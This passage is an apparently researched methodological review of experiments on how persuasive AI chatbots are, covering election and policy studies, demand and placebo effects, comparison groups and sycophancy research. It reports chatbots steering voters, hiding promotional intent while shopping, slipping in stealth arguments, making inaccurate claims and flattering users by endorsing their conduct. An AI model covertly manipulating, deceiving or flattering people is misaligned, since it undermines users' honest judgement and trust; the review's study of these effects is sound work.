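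| Polish election | 2,118 | AI supporting the other candidate | 6–9 percentage points in stated vote |
| Immigration and minimum wage, August | 12,988 | Unrelated video or blank page | 20 and 14 percentage points in the share taking the AI's side |
| Immigration and minimum wage, November | 6,157 | Unrelated video or blank page | 12–19 percentage points, depending on the model |

The effect is in the same direction in every row. This agreement would be weaker evidence if one group had run all the studies, and there is some overlap. David Rand is an author of the conspiracy study, the British study and the election study, and Hause Lin is an author of the last two. The best evidence that the basic effect is real comes from Chen and colleagues at Yale, none of whom is an author of the other studies, although they thank Rand for comments. They used their own survey, newer models and a different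 outcome, and still found large effects on both issues and in both directions.

The experiment by Jiang and colleagues found no clear advantage for a chatbot over a written argument, but this may not conflict with the findings of Hackenburg and colleagues, who made a similar comparison with far more people. Jiang and colleagues estimated the standard chatbot's advantage at the equivalent of about 3 points out of 100. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation beat a 200-word message by 2.9 points with one model and 3.6 with another. The match may be partly luck, since Jiang and colleagues ignored the direction of the shifts. Still, the two studies could easily have measured the same effect, with only the larger one having enough participants for it to be statistically significant.

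### Why the sizes differ

Much of the variation in the table comes from the designs. Lin and colleagues had no neutral group, so their figures combine the effects of two AIs that tried to persuade people in opposite directions. In Canada, people who talked to the AI supporting Mark Carney were 8.4 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for him than people who talked to the AI supporting Pierre Poilievre. But support for Carney in the first group rose by only 5.0 points over the course of the chat. For a campaign estimating the effect of its own chatbot, a figure closer to 5.0 points is more relevant.

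The size of the effect also depends on how the outcome is measured. Chen and colleagues asked people to choose one of five answers, then counted everyone who expressed any support for the policy. Moving from "neither agree nor disagree" to "somewhat agree" therefore counts as a full conversion, but it would be a modest step on a 0–100 slider. The 20 percentage points in Chen and colleagues' study and the 9.4 points in Britain measure different quantities, so they don't show that the newer models are twice as persuasive.

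The size of the effect seems to depend most on the topic. Lin and colleagues used much the same method in each country, but the effects in Canada and Poland were about three times as large as in the United States. They suggest that Americans had already heard so much about Trump, and to a lesser extent Harris, that a few more facts made little difference. This explanation fits the large effect on the little-discussed question of psychedelic drugs, but they proposed it after seeing the results and have not tested it.

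The results on turnout were less consistent across countries. In the American experiment, an AI that supported someone's preferred candidate raised that person's stated likelihood of voting by about 2 points. In Canada there was no significant effect on either side. In Poland the effect appeared among supporters of Rafał Trzaskowski (4.4 points) but not among those of Karol Nawrocki (−2.0, not significant). Most participants had already said they were certain to vote, which left little room for an increase, but so far the evidence that chatbots mobilise supporters comes mainly from one country.

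Chen and colleagues also conclude that chatbots now outperform campaign advertisements. Their direct evidence comes from four models and one issue, immigration, on which the video advertisement raised support by 13.5 percentage points and the chatbots by 20.3, a difference well beyond chance. On the minimum wage, a technical fault replaced the advertisement with a blank page, so the researchers used an estimate from an earlier study of theirs, adjusted for differences between the samples. The second experiment had no advertisement. In the earlier study, chatbots and advertisements had performed about equally. The researchers attribute the change to the newer models, but they did not test an older model alongside them, so a difference in set-up between the studies could also explain it.

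The advertisement, a video of about a minute or less, moved support by 13.5 points, far more than presidential advertisements moved intended votes in the experiments by Coppock, Hill and Vavreck. Opinions on a policy are easier to move than a choice of president, and people in this experiment answered immediately. But if a short video has such a large effect here, the setting must make large effects more likely. That applies to the chatbot's 20 points too, so the gap of about 7 points between the two is more informative than either figure.

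### How much of the change lasted

| Study | Time until follow-up | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories | Two months | All of the average drop |
| British issues | One month | 36–42% |
| US presidential election | More than a month | Possibly about a quarter, but not clearly above zero |
| Immigration and minimum wage | None | Unknown |

The British result is the most reliable of the political ones. If the average effect of 9.4 points fades in the same proportion as GPT-4o's effect did, between 3 and 4 points would remain after a month.

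The American election result is much weaker than it is usually said to be. Vargiu and Nai write that roughly one-third of the effect persisted after a month, and the paper's referees repeated the figure. Lin and colleagues got it by using each person's change during the chat to predict that person's change from the start to the follow-up. The slope was 0.34, which they treated as the share of the effect that lasted. The figure does not come from comparing people who talked to the pro-Harris AI with people who talked to the pro-Trump AI.

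Random error in the ratings can make early change predict later change even if nobody's opinion changes. Suppose each rating misses the person's true opinion by a small random amount. Someone whose first rating came out too low will tend to give higher second and third ratings, so both will show an apparent change from the first. Holding the first rating constant, as the researchers did, does not solve this. The best prediction of the third rating is then roughly midway between the first two, so the slope relating later change to early change is just under 0.5. If the chat also causes temporary shifts that vary between people about as much as the random errors do, the slope falls to about a third, still without any lasting change.

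Lin and colleagues defended their method with simulations, but the simulated ratings from before and just after the chat contained no random error, so the simulations could not reveal the problem. They acknowledge that the analysis is correlational but argue that confounding is unlikely because the first two ratings were only about eight minutes apart. Random error can still affect ratings taken that close together.

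Comparing the two groups directly avoids this problem. At follow-up, the gap in candidate preference was about 26% of its original size and not significantly different from zero. The pro-Harris group was still 3.0 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Harris, with an interval from 0.4 to 5.5. The gap in intention to vote for Trump was 0.04 points, with an interval from −2.6 to 2.6. The researchers reply that the follow-up had too few people to detect an effect that had faded so much. They are right, since 16% of the sample had dropped out and the effect was small to begin with, so their data can't show whether the effect partly persisted or disappeared.

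Researchers don't know why conspiracy beliefs would stay down while political opinions drift back. People hear about candidates every day in the weeks before an election but rarely hear new arguments about the moon landing, so they may encounter less that would reverse a change in a conspiracy belief. Nobody has tested this by following both kinds of belief in the same people. An independent team also needs to repeat the two-month follow-up from the original conspiracy study.

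### The instruction to use information

Hackenburg and colleagues tried eight sets of instructions, including ones to tell stories, appeal to the person's moral values, or use the deep canvassing approach that Broockman and Kalla had tested in door-to-door conversations. The AI was most persuasive when told to supply facts and evidence, which shifted people's views by 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points for an AI told only to be as persuasive as possible. Deep canvassing did worse than that basic instruction.

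They then counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Instructions that produced more claims also produced more persuasion, with each extra claim associated with a further 0.3 points, and the researchers concluded that information density is a key driver of AI persuasion. The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than the evidence from the experiment itself, because they randomised the instructions and not the number of claims. An instruction to use facts may also change the tone, length or confidence of an AI's replies. The correlation across instructions was 0.77, but there were only eight instructions, and the uncertainty interval ran from 0.09 to 0.99.

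Chen and colleagues gave their models exactly the same information instruction and found no overall gain. On the minimum wage in their first experiment, it produced an effect of 13.9 percentage points against 13.3 for a plain instruction. On immigration it did slightly worse, at 19.6 against 21.0. The experiment was large enough to notice a gain of 27% on either issue if there had been one. Results for the individual models went in different directions:

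| Model family | August, plain | August, information | November, plain | November, information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 18.5 | 19.2 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini | 16.4 | 18.2 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| GPT | 17.1 | 12.7 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Grok | 14.8 | 15.6 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

(Effects in percentage points, with both issues combined.)

The researchers read this as a gain for Claude and Grok and a substantial loss for GPT. The loss is convincing because it was larger than chance would easily produce in the first experiment and appeared again with a different GPT model. The gains are less certain. The August differences of 0.7 and 0.8 points mean very little when each figure has a standard error of just over one point, although they had the same sign in November. Gemini's difference changed sign between the two experiments, which used different versions of the model.

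In the British experiments, GPT-4.5 and a version of GPT-4o gained most from the information instruction, so a rule such as "facts work for Claude but not for GPT" would be too simple. The instruction helped some GPT models in one study and harmed others in the next. Its effect depends on the particular model, or on the issues and the participants, and nobody can yet predict it.

To look for an alternative explanation, Chen and colleagues had an AI rate 4,790 of the conversations for their use of ten strategies. Citing sources and numbers had almost no association with how far people's views moved. Calls to action, such as a suggestion to sign a petition, had the strongest association, and GPT-5 used them unusually often when it had the plain instruction. But the influence may run the other way, because a chatbot is more likely to suggest a petition to someone who has already started to agree.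 The researchers acknowledge this, and say that only a trial that randomises the strategies could settle the question.

Lin and colleagues tested the same question by forbidding the AI to use facts. In Canada, the chatbot for Poilievre then raised stated votes for him by 2.5 percentage points from before the chat to after it, compared with 7.2 when it could use facts. The chatbots' effect on candidate preference also shrank without facts in Canada and Poland. In the published reviews of the paper, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, one of *Nature*'s referees called the instruction "extremely lobotomizing" because it told the AI to avoid rationality and critical thinking as well as evidence. A model given that instruction may argue badly for reasons other than missing facts. Even if facts are necessary, telling a model to use more of them may not help, since most models use plenty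 without being told.

Two other findings about how chatbots persuade have held up better. The first is that tailoring the argument to the person adds little. It added 0.4 points in the British experiments, and made no significant difference in Poland and no clear difference in the study by Jiang and colleagues. The second is that false claims do not seem to make chatbots more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it became less accurate and no more persuasive. In the election experiments, the AI supporting the right-leaning candidate made more inaccurate claims in all three countries but did not persuade people any better.

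### Are chatbots more persuasive than people?

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants that compared AI persuaders with human ones. The average difference was g = 0.02. (Hedges' g is a version of d corrected for small samples.) The interval ran from −0.05 to 0.09, so either side could have a slight average advantage.

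AI can have a large effect compared with no message and still be about as persuasive as a human, because the two kinds of study use different comparison groups. Suppose an AI moves people by 9.4 points on an opinion scale, and a human making the case in the same format moves them by 8.9. The AI's effect is 9.4 points compared with no argument but half a point compared with the human, which is a g of 0.02 if the standard deviation is 25.

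The average of 0.02 probably combines settings where the AI was more persuasive than people with settings where it was less persuasive. Hölbling and colleagues found that about 76% of the variation between results reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. They tested whether the model, the topic or the format (a conversation or a single message) explained these differences, and none had a clear effect on its own. Together, the three appeared to explain 82% of the variation, but that analysis estimated six values from only 12 results. The researchers warn that a good fit can easily arise by chance with so few results per estimate.

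There was also a sign that some studies may be missing. Egger's test, which checks whether small studies give systematically different results from large ones, was significant (p = 0.018). Trim-and-fill, which estimates how many results are missing from one side of the distribution, found none. The researchers concluded that the risk of publication bias was low. But neither method works well with 12 results that differ this much, so it would be safer to call the risk unknown.

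The meta-analysis combines different kinds of studies. Seven of the 12 results concern a single written message, and five involve GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which were already old when the search ended in May 2025. Almost half the participants come from one earlier paper by Chen, Kalla and others. Some studies measured a change of opinion, while one asked people how effective they thought a message was. The meta-analysis is a useful correction to claims that AI is superhumanly persuasive, but it provides little evidence about the models people use now.

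### What the referees objected to

*Nature* published the referees' reports on the election study, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, together with the replies. Vargiu and Nai, who were among the referees, signed their reviews and checked that the researchers' code reproduced the main results. The reports are broadly favourable, but some objections remain.

Several of the referees' objections concerned the small effect in the United States. One referee doubted that a shift of 2 to 3 points on a 0–100 scale could matter in a presidential election full of competing messages. Another pointed out that someone who moves from 100 to 98 would still vote the same way. The researchers responded with data on how people said they would vote if the election were held that day. These showed shifts of about 2 percentage points in the United States, and about 10 among people in Canada and Poland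 who had initially preferred another candidate. This answers the second objection well, because a person has to switch to be counted, but it answers the first less well, because participants don't hear competing messages while they chat.

A referee also wrote that people who choose to spend several minutes with a chatbot may be more open to its arguments than voters in general. The researchers largely agreed, and added to the paper that getting people to talk to a political chatbot would be a major challenge, especially supporters of the other side, whose views shifted the most. Vargiu and Nai repeat this reservation in their commentary. Random assignment doesn't solve this problem, because it can't make the participants resemble people who would never have signed up.

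The same referee noted that nobody had measured behaviour, such as turnout or donations. The researchers explained that they had told participants the study's purpose before election day to avoid influencing real votes. This was responsible, but it means the election experiments did not measure actual votes. Their closest measure is the voting intention participants stated minutes after the chat.

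The referees also objected that they could not tell whether the AI would have used its polite, factual style without being instructed to. The researchers had new evidence from Poland, where they had included a version of the chatbot that they told only to persuade, with no advice on how. It used much the same strategies and was about as persuasive as the original (a difference of −1.8 points, with an interval from −6.3 to 2.7). So the result doesn't depend on carefully written instructions, which makes it easier for others to reproduce and for campaigns to copy.

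According to Nature Asia (2025), participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so they could also guess which way the researchers expected their ratings to move. This part of the design did not change between the drafts.

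## Do participants say what they think the researcher wants to hear?

In *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, Orne (1962) argued that people who agree to take part in an experiment usually want it to succeed. When he asked acquaintances for a favour and then told them to do five push-ups, they were amazed and asked "Why?" When he asked similar people to take part in a brief experiment and gave them the same instruction, they typically asked "Where?" He reasoned that people this willing also look for the purpose of a study in its instructions and questions, and may behave in whatever way seems to confirm it. Psychologists call these cues demand characteristics, and the resulting change in people's answers a demand effect. A demand effect can arise from the participant's own guess about the study's purpose, whereas the bias in the priming study by Doyen and colleagues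 came from the experimenters' expectations.

### Three steps, applied to a chat

A demand effect occurs only if participants guess the study's aim, want to help the researcher, and can change their answers.

Participants can easily guess the aim of most persuasion experiments. They rate a policy, a chatbot argues for one side of it, and they rate the policy again. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) measured how obvious the aim is in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. Some participants had an openly persuasive chat about universal basic income (a regular payment from the government to everyone), and others chatted about autumn. The first group scored 1.55 standard deviations higher when asked whether the assistant had been trying to persuade them.

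Lin and colleagues gave participants in their election experiments a vaguer account of the study. *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* reports that participants were told the AI was neutral and the purpose was to see how humans and AI interact. This is hard to reconcile with Nature Asia's statement that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. Even if they weren't told, most had probably realised it after three rounds of argument for one candidate. Neither the referees nor the researchers discuss demand effects in the published reviews.

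It is harder to know whether participants want to help. Someone on Prolific may be taking a fifth survey that day for the money and care little about the science. They still have some reason to be agreeable, since researchers decide whether to approve their work. Others may dislike being pushed toward an answer and report less change than they feel, so demand can make an effect look smaller as well as larger.

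How easily participants can give the answer they think the researcher wants depends on what the experiment measures. They can't solve more fraction problems just to please a researcher, though they could try less hard. Moving a slider from 50 to 60 takes no effort. Answers about mood and loneliness are probably the easiest to shift, because people only vaguely remember how often they felt lonely last week and can choose a slightly better answer without feeling dishonest. Someone who thinks they ought to feel calmer may even start to feel calmer, in which case their answer is sincere but the chatbot's replies didn't cause the change.

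### What happens when researchers reveal the hypothesis

The simplest test is to tell some randomly chosen participants what the researchers expect, and see whether their answers move towards it. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, did this while repeating five existing experiments with more than 12,000 people. In one, participants saw a résumé with a name that suggested the applicant's race. In another, they read about a welfare recipient who was described as unlucky. Telling participants the hypothesis did not reliably lead them to confirm it, even when the researchers offered them money for answers that matched it.

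The hints may have failed because participants weren't paying attention. *Hey, participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), a blog post about noise in online surveys, attributes this explanation to Gaurav Sood. If this explanation is right, the result is less reassuring for chatbot studies, because people have to read at least some of what a chatbot writes in order to reply.

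*No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (2025) partly answers the objection. The researchers recruited 2,254 people through Prolific for three experiments and told some of them the hypothesis. One experiment was a dictator game, in which a person decides how to split money with someone else. Another presented a moral dilemma, and the third tried to change attitudes towards a group. Telling participants the hypothesis significantly changed what they believed it to be, so many of them must have read the information. The researchers found no evidence that it changed how participants split the money, how they judged the dilemma, or their attitudes towards the group.

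These experiments could still have missed a small effect. If they were equal in size, each had about 375 people per group. An estimate of zero would have a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.14 standard deviations, or 3.6 points on an opinion scale with a standard deviation of 25. That would rule out a demand effect as large as the 9.4-point change in the British persuasion study, but not one as large as the 2 to 3-point change in the American election study.

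### Asking for demand in both directions

de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2019), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, proposed a method that doesn't require demand to be absent. Researchers deliberately create it, by telling some participants that they expect higher answers and others that they expect lower ones. The gap between those groups shows how far people will move to please. If the cues in the ordinary experiment are no stronger than the hints, the answers people would give without any demand must lie somewhere within that gap.

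Suppose researchers apply this to a chatbot that argues for a policy, with these invented average ratings out of 100:

| | Told to expect lower ratings | No hint | Told to expect higher ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argues for the policy | 57 | 60 | 62 |
| Chatbot discusses something else | 49 | 51 | 52 |

Without hints, the treatment effect is 60 − 51 = 9 points. In the worst case, people in the first group had raised their ratings to please the researchers and people in the second had lowered theirs. Their answers without demand would then have been 57 and 52, for an effect of 5 points. In the opposite case, the effect would be 62 − 49 = 13 points. Demand can therefore explain at most 4 of the 9 points. (A real study would also have to allow for chance error in all these averages, which would widen the range.)

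The estimated range depends on how strong the hints are. If the researchers instead asked for high or low ratings as a personal favour, average ratings might range from 45 to 72 in the first group and from 40 to 63 in the second. The effect could then be anywhere from −18 to 32 points, which is too wide a range to be useful. Hints that are too weak are worse, because they produce a narrow range that people will wrongly trust.

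de Quidt and colleagues tried the method on 11 standard tasks and found that mild hints in opposite directions moved answers apart by an average of 0.13 standard deviations. That is about 3 points on an opinion scale with a standard deviation of 25. Demand of that size would account for about a third of the average effect in the British study, and could account for the whole effect in the American election.

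### Why these results may not apply to chatbots

A later review by de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects*, concludes that good design is normally enough to deal with demand effects. Their advice is for experimental economists, who usually have people make choices with real money at stake, but most chatbot researchers ask for ratings, which participants can change without losing any money.

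The hints in these tests were also only one sentence long, while a chatbot may argue for ten minutes. People often concede points in such a conversation, and after typing "that's a good point" they may feel that their second rating should agree with it. If a conversation is a stronger cue than a hint, the bounding method gives too narrow a range.

Asking the same question before and after the treatment could make participants more likely to say what they think the researcher wants to hear, because they can remember their first answer and guess how it is expected to change. Scott Clifford, Geoffrey Sheagley and Spencer Piston tested this in 2021 and recommended asking before and after whenever possible, since it makes estimates more precise and did not seem to distort them. *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments* found 88 papers that cited their study solely to justify the practice.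 But their evidence comes from six experiments, all with convenience samples of fairly professional survey-takers.

None of this evidence comes from studies that measured mood or loneliness over several weeks. Participants in such a trial fill in the same questionnaire repeatedly, know they have been using a companion chatbot, and may have come to like it, so the effect of a hint in a dictator game is weak evidence of how they will answer.

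Velez and colleagues tested both an obvious attempt at persuasion and a hidden one. An open chat about basic income moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations. Other participants spent eight weeks with an assistant that slipped in arguments about basic income when the conversation allowed, and their opinions moved by 0.034 standard deviations. They rated the assistant only 0.13 standard deviations more likely to be trying to persuade them. We would expect this pattern if participants were saying what they thought the researchers wanted to hear, but it isn't good evidence that they were, because the hidden treatment was much weaker. Four in ten people in that treatment never encountered an argument, and the sentences that named basic income had a median total of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat. The researchers cancelled a second survey planned for four weeks later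 because the hidden effect was so small, so nobody knows how much of the open chat's effect lasted.

### When people expect an AI to help

Participants who expect an AI to help them may sincerely feel that they did better, as patients sometimes do after a sugar pill. This differs from demand, where participants report the improvement they think the researcher wants. Researchers test for expectation effects by telling people that an AI is assisting them when there is no AI.

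In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (Kosch, Welsch and colleagues, 2022), researchers gave people word puzzles and told some of them that an AI was adjusting the difficulty, in one version by analysing their faces through a webcam. In *AI enhances our performance* (Kloft, Welsch and colleagues, 2023), researchers flashed a letter on a screen for a twentieth of a second and asked participants which of two letters it was. They told half of the participants that the AI had improved earlier users' performance, and the other half that it was unreliable and had worsened performance and raised stress. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026), students clicked on targets with an ordinary office mouse. The researchers told them in one round that AI was steadying the cursor, and in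 another strapped each student's hand to a fake biosensor.

| Study | People | Expected performance with the AI | Ratings afterwards | Measured performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosch and colleagues | 369 and 100 | Higher | Higher | No significant difference in errors |
| Kloft and colleagues | 64 | Higher, even after a negative description | Higher | Better on average |
| von Felten and colleagues | 28 | Higher | No difference in workload or usability | No difference |

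All three studies found raised expectations, but the evidence for better performance is much weaker. Kloft and colleagues used a statistical model of decision-making and estimated that people gathered information faster when they thought the AI was on. But everyone did the task both believing the AI was on and believing it was off, so they may have tried harder when they thought it was on. Kosch and colleagues found that people with higher expectations solved more puzzles, but people who are good at puzzles have reason to expect more of themselves. The mouse study's sample size was chosen to detect only effects of medium size or larger, so the study can't exclude a small one.

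The wish to please the researchers may have affected the expectations too. Von Felten and colleagues read students a technical description of each AI and then asked how well they thought they would do with it compared with the other set-ups, a question to which "better" is the polite answer. The negative description in the letter task did not lower expectations, and this happened again in an online study of 95 people. Participants who were following the researchers' cues should have expected to do worse.

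Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues at MIT found something similar in a 2023 experiment with a mental-health chatbot. They told each participant that the chatbot had caring, manipulative or no motives, although everyone talked to the same system. People who came to see it as caring also rated it as more trustworthy, more empathetic and better at its job. Fewer than half of those told it was manipulative believed this. People partly chose what to believe, so the comparison between those with different beliefs isn't fully randomised, but it shows that ratings of a chatbot can depend on more than what it writes.

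Expectation and demand effects have different consequences for policy. If people outside a study also expect a therapy chatbot to help, they will get some of the benefit that comes from expecting it, but a demand effect should disappear once no researcher is asking. A trial that compares a therapy chatbot with a waiting list can't separate either effect from the effect of the therapy.

### Delays, real money and cover stories

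Researchers can reduce this problem by asking again later, in a survey that seems unrelated. Broockman and Kalla did this in their canvassing experiments, so voters had little reason to connect the questions with the person who had come to their door. Even a day's break can help to hide a study's aim. If the effect is still there in the later survey, politeness towards the researcher is an unlikely explanation, but a smaller effect is harder to interpret because real persuasion also fades. The drop to 36–42% of the original effect in the British study could reflect both fading persuasion and less politeness.

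Before their main experiment, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with the assistant, which was instructed to be positive about it for some and balanced for others. Both groups therefore had much the same clues about the topic, and neither chat was openly a campaign. The positive version moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, and the difference was still 0.101 three weeks later. Demand could explain part of the later difference only if people had noticed the slant and still cared about it. Both differences are well below the 0.36 for the open chat on basic income, but the topics and instructions differed too.

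Researchers can also reduce the incentive to please them by choosing an outcome that costs participants money. The last of the four experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) measured how much real money people gave to Save the Children after a conversation of about ten minutes. This is better evidence than a rating, although someone who has just heard an appeal for a charity can still guess what the researchers hope for.

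*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) used money differently, to test whether people valued the products they chose while shopping with a chatbot that promoted some of them. When promoted products were labeled "Sponsored" and people were told in advance that the chatbot would promote some products, 55.5% still chose a promoted one. They may have been trying to cooperate, since the notice told them the chatbot's purpose. The researchers therefore tested whether people would keep what they had chosen or take $1 instead. People who had picked a product just to be cooperative should have readily taken the dollar, but participants in the persuasion groups valued their choices at least as much as those who had chosen without persuasion.

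When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intent, only 40.7% of participants chose a promoted product. Participants may have felt less pressure to do what the researchers wanted because the persuasion was less obvious, or the chatbot may have argued less forcefully to keep its intent hidden.

Cover stories help less in chatbot studies than in most psychology experiments, because the chatbot itself reveals the aim. The wording of the questions can reveal it too. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), the researchers tried to limit the pressure to give the expected answer by not drawing attention to the persuasion. After the chat, however, they asked people "to reassess your opinion on public expenditures", which comes close to asking them to change it.

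Giving the comparison group a chatbot too makes the groups more alike in effort and in any politeness towards the machine. It doesn't equalise demand if one chatbot argues about a policy and the other discusses autumn, because only the first group can tell which way the researchers expect its answers to move. It is better to compare two persuaders who argue for the same side. In *AI out-persuades expert humans*, people talked to either a human or an AI without being told which. Both groups heard a case for the same position, so a difference between them is hard to attribute to demand.

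### Human or AI: labelling the same words

Some researchers keep the text the same and change only what they say about its source. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed about 1,600 Americans policy messages written by an AI. They told some people that the author was an AI, told others that it was a human expert, and told the rest nothing about the author. The messages moved opinions by nearly 10 points on average, and the labels made no significant difference, although more than nine in ten people believed the labels. Esther Boissin and colleagues (2025) found that conversations with an AI reduced conspiracy beliefs by similar amounts whether people thought they were talking to an AI or a human. In their replies to *Nature*'s referees, Lin and colleagues used early versions of both studies to argue that special trust in machines is unlikely to explain AI persuasion.

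*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* tested a label in a live chat with 1,500 British adults. Support for a policy rose by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 with a prominent "AI-generated" label. The researchers could exclude a difference of more than 3.7 points in either direction. But 98–99% of people in every group knew they had talked to an AI, and 29.5% of the group with no label remembered seeing one. The test shows that the label is a weak safeguard, but it provides little evidence of how people would respond if they thought the chatbot was human.

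Labelling studies can rule out the idea that people agree mainly because they trust, or want to please, a machine in particular. They can't detect a wish to please the researchers, though. Everyone reads arguments for the same side and answers the same researchers, so that wish would raise the ratings equally under every label.

The third group in the British experiment comes closer to a test of demand. Before the chat, the researchers told these participants that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion and which position it would argue for. If participants were changing their ratings mainly to go along with the chatbot, this warning should have made that easier and produced a larger shift. Instead, the shift was half as large, at 6.3 points. People in this group also reported arguing back more in their heads.

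This is evidence against simple compliance, but these participants may have concluded from the card they saw that the researchers now wanted them to resist. The card reads like a warning because it had a highlighted box beginning with the word "Important" and revealed that the chatbot would conceal its goal. Researchers could test this explanation by keeping the card and adding a sentence that tells half of the participants that the researchers expect most people to resist, and the other half that they expect most people to be persuaded.

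## How far does the result depend on what the chatbot is compared with?

Even if every participant answers honestly, the result depends on what the researchers have the comparison group do, because a treatment effect is a difference between two groups. In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* (2026), Ben Tappin, one of the researchers behind the large British persuasion study, argues that a chatbot has an effect only relative to an alternative, and that changing the alternative can change the size of the effect or turn a benefit into a harm. Similarly, a new drug may work better than a sugar pill but worse than the drug patients already take.

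In an example Tappin gives, researchers questioned people about American crime rates and vaccine safety after they had explored the topics with ChatGPT, searched the internet, or done neither. The ChatGPT users gave more accurate answers than people who had done neither, but their accuracy was indistinguishable from that of people who had searched. In studies that compared chatbots with material by scientific experts, chatbot users sometimes ended up less accurate. Most of this work used older versions of ChatGPT, so the results may be different now.

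### The effect on society as a weighted sum

Tappin argues that for anyone who wants to know what chatbots do to society, there is one correct comparison: whatever people would have been doing otherwise. That is usually a mixture, since one person gives up an hour of television and another gives up a phone call to her sister. The effect on users is then a weighted sum over all the activities that the chatbot replaces:

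effect = Σ (share of users who would have done the activity) × (outcome with the chatbot − outcome with the activity)

Suppose that an hour with a chatbot leaves people 0.2 standard deviations less lonely than an hour alone, but 0.3 more lonely than an hour with a friend. (These numbers are invented.)

| Otherwise alone | Otherwise with a friend | Calculation | Effect on loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
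| 70% | 30% | 0.7 × (−0.2) + 0.3 × 0.3 | −0.05, a benefit |
| 50% | 50% | 0.5 × (−0.2) + 0.5 × 0.3 | +0.05, a harm |

The sign of the overall effect changes when 60% of users would otherwise have been alone, even though the chatbot and the two experimental results are the same in both rows. Researchers could run two flawless trials, one comparing the chatbot with being alone and the other comparing it with seeing friends, and still not know whether it makes people more or less lonely overall, because that also depends on what share of users fall into each group.

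The differences in the formula also have to hold for the people who would have done each activity if they hadn't used the chatbot. A trial that sends randomly chosen people to see a friend measures the average effect of seeing a friend across all participants. People who replace time with friends with a chatbot may have less supportive friends, or may find company tiring. If so, they would lose less by switching than the average participant would.

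Researchers can estimate a chatbot's overall effect by giving it to some people and leaving others to carry on as usual. They don't have to measure how much of each activity the chats replace, because the comparison group keeps doing those activities in their usual proportions. But this works only if the chats replace the same activities in the trial as they do in everyday life. Someone paid to chat for 15 minutes a day may be giving up 15 minutes of paid surveys.

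### Sycophancy: approval against condemnation

Besides their live-chat experiment, Cheng and colleagues ran two in which people imagined themselves in someone else's dispute. The disputes came from a Reddit forum where users vote on whether the poster behaved badly. The researchers picked four posts in which users had condemned the poster but GPT-4o had not. Participants read one post, then a reply that either sided with the poster or condemned them.

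| Experiment | People | Felt in the right | Willing to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying the reply's tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined dispute, varying the reply's supposed source | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Own dispute, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

(Differences in points on seven-point scales between people who got approval and people who got condemnation.)

In an exploratory analysis, the researchers also read letters that participants had written to the other person in the dispute. Among those who had read a condemning reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one. Writing a letter is closer to behaviour than giving a rating, although nobody sent the letters.

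The live chat had the same two extremes. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4o, according to the preprint by Cheng and colleagues. The researchers instructed one to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The comparison chatbot was as biased as the sycophantic one, in the opposite direction. The researchers had asked for ambiguous disputes, so some participants had presumably done little wrong. If the comparison chatbot talked such a person into feeling guilty, the researchers would count the resulting difference between the groups as harm from sycophancy.

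Without a neutral group, nobody can tell how much of the 1.03-point difference came from approval and how much from condemnation. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that people often took "neutral" replies as approval. That is a reasonable reason to leave out a neutral group, but it also suggests that such a group would have scored closer to the sycophantic group, in which case much of the difference came from condemnation.

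### Who would have given the advice instead?

The same paper found that AI endorses users' actions 49% more often than humans do, a figure that has been widely quoted. In one of the cases behind it, which The Decoder reports, someone asked whether it was all right to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The top-voted human answer was that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had not provided bins.

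The figure appears to be a difference in percentage points, which makes it larger than it sounds. On ordinary requests for advice, human replies endorsed what the person had done 39% of the time, while the models did so about 87% of the time on average, 48 points more. These rates count only replies that clearly approved or disapproved, which for a typical model were 885 of 3,027. Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern when they also counted the vaguer replies.

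The human replies came from Reddit users and advice columnists. On the forum posts, the models sided with the user in 51% of cases. The human rate was bound to be 0%, because the researchers had selected posts where the forum's majority had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Even a panel of sensible people would sometimes disagree with that majority and side with the poster.

Tappin objects that most people who have a quarrel talk to a spouse or a friend rather than turning to Reddit or an advice columnist. Spouses and friends may well take their side more often than a stranger would, and perhaps more often than a chatbot. Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University made a similar criticism in a letter to *Science* in July 2026, writing that "Humans are also likely to behave sycophantically" (quoted in Simanaitis, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, 2026). In their reply, *Social calibration of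 sycophantic AI* (2026), Cheng and colleagues agree that no single human standard is perfect, because people use AI in several roles. They chose strangers with no stake in the dispute to test whether a tool that many users regard as neutral and objective sides with the user more than outsiders do. They add that their result held when they used judgments from paid online workers instead. They say it is an open question whether people close to the user would differ more or less from the AI.

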